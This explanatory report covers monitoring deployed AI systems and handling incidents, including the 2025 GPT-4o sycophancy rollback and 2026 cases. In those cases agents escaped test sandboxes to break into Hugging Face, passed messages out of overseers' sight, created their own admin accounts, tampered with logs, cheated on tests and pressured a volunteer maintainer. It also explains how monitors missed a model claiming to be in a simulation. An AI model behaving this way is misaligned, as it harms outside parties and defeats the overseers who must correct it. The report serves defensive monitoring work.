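One inexpensive check is to run the same few hundred prompts every week and after every update. Because the prompts stay fixed, any change in the results too large to be chance must come from the system. The test cannot detect a change in what users ask, and it can miss a change in the right answers. A model that still gives last year's tax threshold will pass until somebody updates the answer key. The prompts also become less useful if they leak into a model's training data or if the model recognises them as a test.

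Reviewers can measure quality in real use by reading a random sample of conversations, but small changes are hard to see this way. If 5% of answers are bad and reviewers read 400 conversations a week, their weekly estimate will usually fall between about 3% and 7%. To detect a rise from 5% to 6% reliably, they would have to read roughly 8,000 conversations from before the change and 8,000 from after it.

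Operators therefore use a second model to grade the answers, as OpenAI did when it checked the forecasts from its deployment simulations. The grader makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. When 5% of answers are bad, it will report 9.25%. An operator who knows both rates can recover the true figure:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

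= (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

People have to grade a sample themselves to learn the two rates, and repeat this whenever the grader changes. If an update to the grader raised its false alarm rate to 8%, the reported share of bad answers would jump to about 12% even though the product had not changed. Operators can guard against this by having the new grader mark a stored set of old conversations.

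User ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but most users never give them. A participant in a workshop for Rao and colleagues' NIST report warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Users also cannot mark down an error they do not notice. A tenant may give a wrong answer about tenancy law a thumbs-up because it was clear and polite, then discover the mistake months later without connecting it to the rating.

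Reading conversations also raises a privacy problem, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups large enough to hide any one person. Clio can reveal changes in use that nobody thought to look for, such as a sudden rise in questions about a new drug.

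This privacy protection also hides detail. If a tool hides every group with fewer than 100 users, a dangerous fault that affected 40 people would not appear. Rao and colleagues quote other limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. Clio cannot show for certain what a user intended, and its findings may not apply to other companies' systems. Chat data also cannot directly show the full effects of AI on society. Clio is therefore more useful for seeing how the inputs change than for judging whether the answers are good.

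### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

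OpenAI had several chances to notice before the release:

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them specifically measured flattery |
| Safety tests that can block a release | No objection that stopped the update | They dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial measured approval, which flattery can increase |
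| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures |

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used similar ratings to judge the result, so the user trial was not independent evidence. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its advice is good. Only the experts' impressions correctly indicated a problem, and OpenAI later called its decision to launch anyway "the wrong call".

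OpenAI also had a written rule against this behaviour. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). But no test in the release process checked whether the model followed it.

Monitoring after the release worked better. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was very fast compared with the sepsis model, but the update had already reached the whole service.

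A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the fault any sooner. The trial was already a small rollout, and it failed to reveal the fault because of what OpenAI measured. To catch it, someone would also have had to read a sample of the conversations and judge whether the advice was sound.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is people's judgment. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was consistent with the second promise. Testing for sycophancy addresses a known fault, but the next fault may be one nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the sycophantic update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, so a company whose staff relied on ChatGPT had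 no reason to rerun its own checks that week.

### What practitioners say is missing

For NIST's report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 people at a larger event. They also reviewed 87 papers published by June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team classified extracts from the papers in the same way. The researchers did not test monitoring tools, so their report is good evidence of where practitioners struggle but not of which methods work.

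Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards. They often did not know what to measure, how large a change should trigger action, or what to do after an alert. Shared tools are also hard to build because the right measures depend on the use, and a bank's measure of a good answer would be of little help to a hospital.

Visibility is limited partly because of how companies supply AI. Developers and their customers each see only part of what happens, and both may be unaware of employees who use AI through personal accounts. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor because their developers may not know who is running them. Developers also cannot recall these models once people have downloaded them.

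Sharing information could fill some of these gaps, but no central body collects reports of faults, and each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, and privacy law may prevent them from sharing logs. If three banks each notice that the same model has started to misread one kind of payslip, each may assume the problem is local.

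The longest list of gaps concerned human factors, meaning how people and systems affect each other. Rao and colleagues think this area may be relatively neglected, because it took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published research. Operators often do not know whether their users are doctors or children, what those users want, or how their behaviour changes over months of use. The harm from the GPT-4o update involved human factors. A reviewer might have found each flattering reply harmless, but together the replies could have seriously harmed someone who asked for advice every day.

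Participants also disagreed about how often to check, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The frequency should depend on how much harm can build up between checks. A lender that makes 20 loans a day can review them monthly, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs daily checks in the first week after an update.

### Measures that work for a general system

The table lists Rao and colleagues' six categories of monitoring, with the central question for each and an assessment of what an operator can already measure when a system does many kinds of work.

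| Category | Central question | Usable measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Results on fixed tests and on tasks a computer can check | Right answers for open-ended work |
| Operations | Is the service reliable? | Uptime, speed, failed requests, computing cost | Complete logs when several companies supply the parts |
| Human factors | Does it serve its users well? | Ratings, corrections, abandoned tasks | Whether users trust it too much, and how it changes them |
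| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Blocked requests, success rates of known attacks | New attacks, and deception by the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Whether logs, notices and reports exist and are on time | Whether overseers are effective, and how often users break the terms of service |
| Large-scale effects | Does it benefit society? | Broad patterns of use | Agreed measures of benefit, and harms spread thinly over many people |

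Operations is the only category in which operators can largely reuse existing tools, because these can detect a failed request without knowing what the task was. Functionality and security have usable measures for known problems. In compliance, confirming that a document exists is much easier than confirming that the practice it describes is working. Measures for human factors are weak, since user ratings can improve while the advice gets worse. Hardly any measures of large-scale effects apply to a single system.

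An operator can measure a general system's functionality more easily by treating it as a collection of separate jobs. A company that uses one model to sort invoices, answer customers and draft contracts could keep a fixed test, a sample of reviewed work and an alert level for each job. An overall score could hide a serious decline in one of them. If contracts make up 2% of the work and their error rate rises from 5% to 30%, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point. When employees find a new use for the model, the company has no past results for that use, so people would need to review the work until there are enough results to set an alert level.

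## Monitoring autonomous agents and handling incidents

Error rates are a poor measure of risk when an agent can do serious damage with a single action. If an agent pays 50,000 invoices correctly and then sends £80,000 to a fraudster, its error rate barely changes. The operator also has to watch what agents do in individual sessions and be ready to stop them.

Testing beforehand cannot replace monitoring, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only while the company was monitoring the model in internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

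### What an operator needs to record

To explain the £80,000 payment, an investigator needs a record of everything that could have led to it.

| Record | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Instructions, with the source of each | Did anyone ask for this payment, and did they have the authority? |
| Permissions at the time | Could the agent pay this much without approval? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent read, and what did it send to the bank? |
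| Outputs, with any written reasoning | What did the agent tell the staff? |
| Versions of the model, standing instructions and tools | Can the investigator rerun the step under the same conditions? |
| Human approvals | Who approved the payment, and what did they see? |

The source of an instruction matters because agents now take instructions from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised that its task did not cover attacking an outside company and paused. It went ahead when another agent gave it permission. A log of only the operator's instructions would not have shown why the agent went ahead.

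A recorded approval may also be poor evidence that the user considered the request carefully. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of its agents' requests for permission, and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. An investigator can judge an approval better if the log includes how long the user took to give it.

Operators may discover a gap in their logs only after something has gone wrong. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company was neither logging nor monitoring this employee's use of AI. The agent started sub-agents, and the company found out about them when one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

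A complete log can still be wrong if the agent can change it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that at least 20% of the OpenAI agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and that some succeeded on a small scale. The tampering was meant to fool the program that scored their test, not human investigators. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the outside investigators were reading a different copy of the record. An operator can reduce such doubts by comparing the agent's log with one kept by the system that received its commands, such as a bank's.

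### Screening, review and human decision

People cannot read millions of sessions, so operators usually work in stages. A screen that takes little compute, such as a set of fixed rules, a probe or a small model, checks every session. A more capable model reads the sessions that the screen flags, and a person decides what to do about those that still look bad.

Anthropic used the automated stages to search its past records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

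If harmful sessions are rare, most of the screen's alerts will be false, as with a probe for a rare behaviour, so the second review is important for filtering out false alerts. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions are harmful, and the screen catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If the second review keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones will remain.

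| Stage | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the screen | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

If a person needs 15 minutes for each alert, the second review cuts their work from about 2,500 hours to 45. It also adds nine missed cases, for a total of 19.

Operators have to measure these rates on sessions that people have already judged. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests of hacking ability, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples that staff had found by hand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound. When AISI asked the models themselves, they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less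 than half of the time, so an operator cannot rely on asking the agent instead.

The calculation also assumes that the two stages err independently, so that the second review is as accurate on flagged sessions as on any others. If both stages use similar models, they will often flag the same harmless sessions. If the second review passed on 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, people would have 2,000 of them to read. Similar models may also miss the same harmful sessions. An operator who used the second model to check the first would then find few missed sessions and wrongly conclude that the first model had missed few.

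The monitor may also resemble the agent it watches, so an argument that convinced the agent may convince the monitor. Anthropic used records of three of its incidents to test two of its safeguards, one that checks each action before it happens and another that reviews sessions afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the live check would have blocked | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
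| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it, flagging about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, because the model wrote down that it had caused harm |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the reviewing model, another Claude, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the reviewer flagged about 50% of actions. But without the reasoning, it would probably have missed the research model's incident. An operator could run the review both with and without the reasoning and raise an alert if either review flags an action, though this could nearly double the false alerts.

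Anthropic's test does not establish that the similarity between the models was to blame, since another company's model might have accepted the same claim. The test does support using different kinds of monitor, because the later review caught the incident on which the live check did worst and missed the one on which the live check did best. With only three incidents, that pattern could be luck.

Even a good monitor catches few harmful sessions if it checks only a small share of activity. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in a part of its activity that it sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the two-stage system in the example would catch an average of 0.16 harmful sessions instead of 81.

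### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' agents have, so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were mistaken, and OpenAI says the break-in did not improve their scores.

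OpenAI already monitored agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. Its ordinary security tools did raise alerts, and some staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp that agents were communicating |
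| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
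| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | Stopped the tests, made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in, and learned nine days after the break-in began that its agents were responsible. More monitoring would have produced a clearer warning, but the team that noticed the behaviour in May already had the tools it needed. It lacked a rule about whom to tell and somebody who had to act on the information.

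In August, OpenAI announced changes that address both problems. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

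In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, staff who are unsure now need a reason to let a test continue. Half an hour is still a long time for agents, which exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average during the attack. OpenAI is therefore working towards systems that can shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

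OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company investigated the incident with monitors it had tuned, with hindsight, to recognise this kind of behaviour. If the current system shares that tuning, its success on July's records is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

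AISI had a similar failure in the same month. It was comparing seven models on simulated computer networks and had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

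The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of the 28th, when a general security system flagged unusual data leaving its network. No monitor was watching the tests as they ran. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI had also had a warning. A week earlier, it had published an account of a model that ran code on an outside service while trying to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI then secured its systems further, but it concedes that it was too slow to revisit its earlier judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

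In its incident report, AISI promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Internet access would now need a specific justification. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It has also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

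About 8% of AISI's test runs included unauthorised actions, and for Mythos 5 it was about one run in five. If 800 of 10,000 runs are harmful, the screen from the earlier example produces 720 true alerts and only nine false ones. Monitoring is therefore easiest to justify in high-risk testing, because almost every alert deserves attention. Yet neither organisation had a monitor that followed what the agents were doing during such testing.

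Tasks that were or seemed impossible played a part in both incidents. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where one did. Operators could therefore add a screen that takes very little compute and flags any agent that has worked for a long time without progress.

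### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

After a serious alert, an operator usually pauses the agent first. OpenAI received its alert just after noon (UTC) on 19 July and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Much of that day's damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in those hours, when agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys and gained control of a research cluster.

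Stopping one task does not stop the model from running elsewhere. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found another version still running. An operator needs an up-to-date list of every place where a model, its copies or models derived from it are running.

Withdrawing a permission is a milder measure. The invoice agent could keep preparing payments after losing permission to send them. This works only if the agent has not gained access another way. OpenAI's staff, for example, had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

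The operator may then restore an earlier version. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in early July, it wiped the message board, but then resumed testing with a model that had been trained while agents were using the board. By 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI had not restored an earlier version of the model, which still had the habits it had learned. Before returning to an older model, an operator should check that it does not have the same fault. Restoring an earlier version cannot undo a payment or an email, so the operator needs the recipient's help with those.

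Finding the cause takes longer, and the first explanation may be incomplete. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests. An outside partner's mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, and Anthropic initially thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. The company later reran Mythos 5 from several points in the record, altering the evidence that the systems were real. Making this evidence clearer did not meaningfully change what the model did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case the model stopped. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

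Anthropic then examined the model's training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that it could not complete a task. Anthropic released the version without these exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause of the incident. If Anthropic had stopped investigating at the partner's error, it would have fixed the network connection but stood by its training decision.

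Those affected by an incident need to know early, because they may be able to change passwords or warn their customers. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already found the break-in itself. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August, about seven months after it happened, so the people affected didn't know about it during that time. Legal reporting deadlines would not have helped them, because these usually start when the company learns of the incident.

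### The cost of stopping

Stopping an agent can itself do harm if an organisation depends on it. A company that pauses its invoice agent pays some suppliers late, and a hospital that switches off a system for sorting urgent cases may delay treatment. Suppose that a pause costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability p that the alert is real satisfies

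p > C / L

If a day without the invoice agent costs £20,000 and a real fault would lose £500,000, a day's pause is justified when the chance of a real fault exceeds 4%. An alert that has passed the second review in the earlier example, with a 45% chance of being real, easily meets that threshold, but an alert from the screen alone, at 0.9%, does not. A one-hour pause costs about £830, which lowers the threshold to 0.17%, so even an alert from the screen would justify stopping briefly while someone checks it. But if such alerts came every hour, the agent would hardly ever run. Fast review and few false alerts therefore make it easier for an operator to stop the agent, as well as keeping the operator better informed.

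The AI companies have shown that they will accept some of these drawbacks. Besides OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and that some were still waiting for a manual review. But both companies were pausing their own research. Switching off a model that thousands of businesses rely on would be a harder decision, because it would mostly hurt people who had no part in the incident.

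An operator can make that decision easier in advance by keeping a second model ready, rehearsing the switch, and making sure that enough staff can still do the essential work by hand. This last step gets more expensive as the agent takes on more work, because the people who used to do it move to other jobs or leave. If a company's agents all run on one model, a fault in that model could stop them all at once, along with any monitors that use it.

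### What incident reports reveal

The reports from the summer of 2026 are unusually detailed, but they are weakest on the monitoring failure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues confirm that OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope. Outsiders must therefore rely on OpenAI to explain why staff did not act on the warnings in May and June, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing that question.

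OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They had six days at the company and, according to Semafor, transcripts as long as roughly 10,000 novels, so they used AI to analyse them. They may have missed anything the AI overlooked or misread. Anthropic has given METR longer to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, starting with eight weeks, and permits its employees to share confidential information.

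Early accounts often need correcting. Anthropic wrote in July that its earliest incidents dated from April, but it later found one from January. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its account of how long the attack lasted and which outside parties were involved. Public databases depend on other people's accounts, so they can also contain small errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* dates the start of the AISI incident to 26 July, a day later than the institute's own report. A company that changes its safeguards in response to a first report should check them again when the corrections appear.

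These reports also do not show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic found four incidents among 481 million transcripts, but many of those transcripts came from sessions in which the model had no internet access and could not have attacked anyone. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 came from tests that invited hacking, with safeguards switched off. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often an agent deployed to pay invoices, for example, would behave this way.

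For a fuller picture, companies would need to report incidents that caused no harm as well as those that became public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 cases in which leading developers' agents went against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or falsified results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and examine their training data, which the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not do with the main model.
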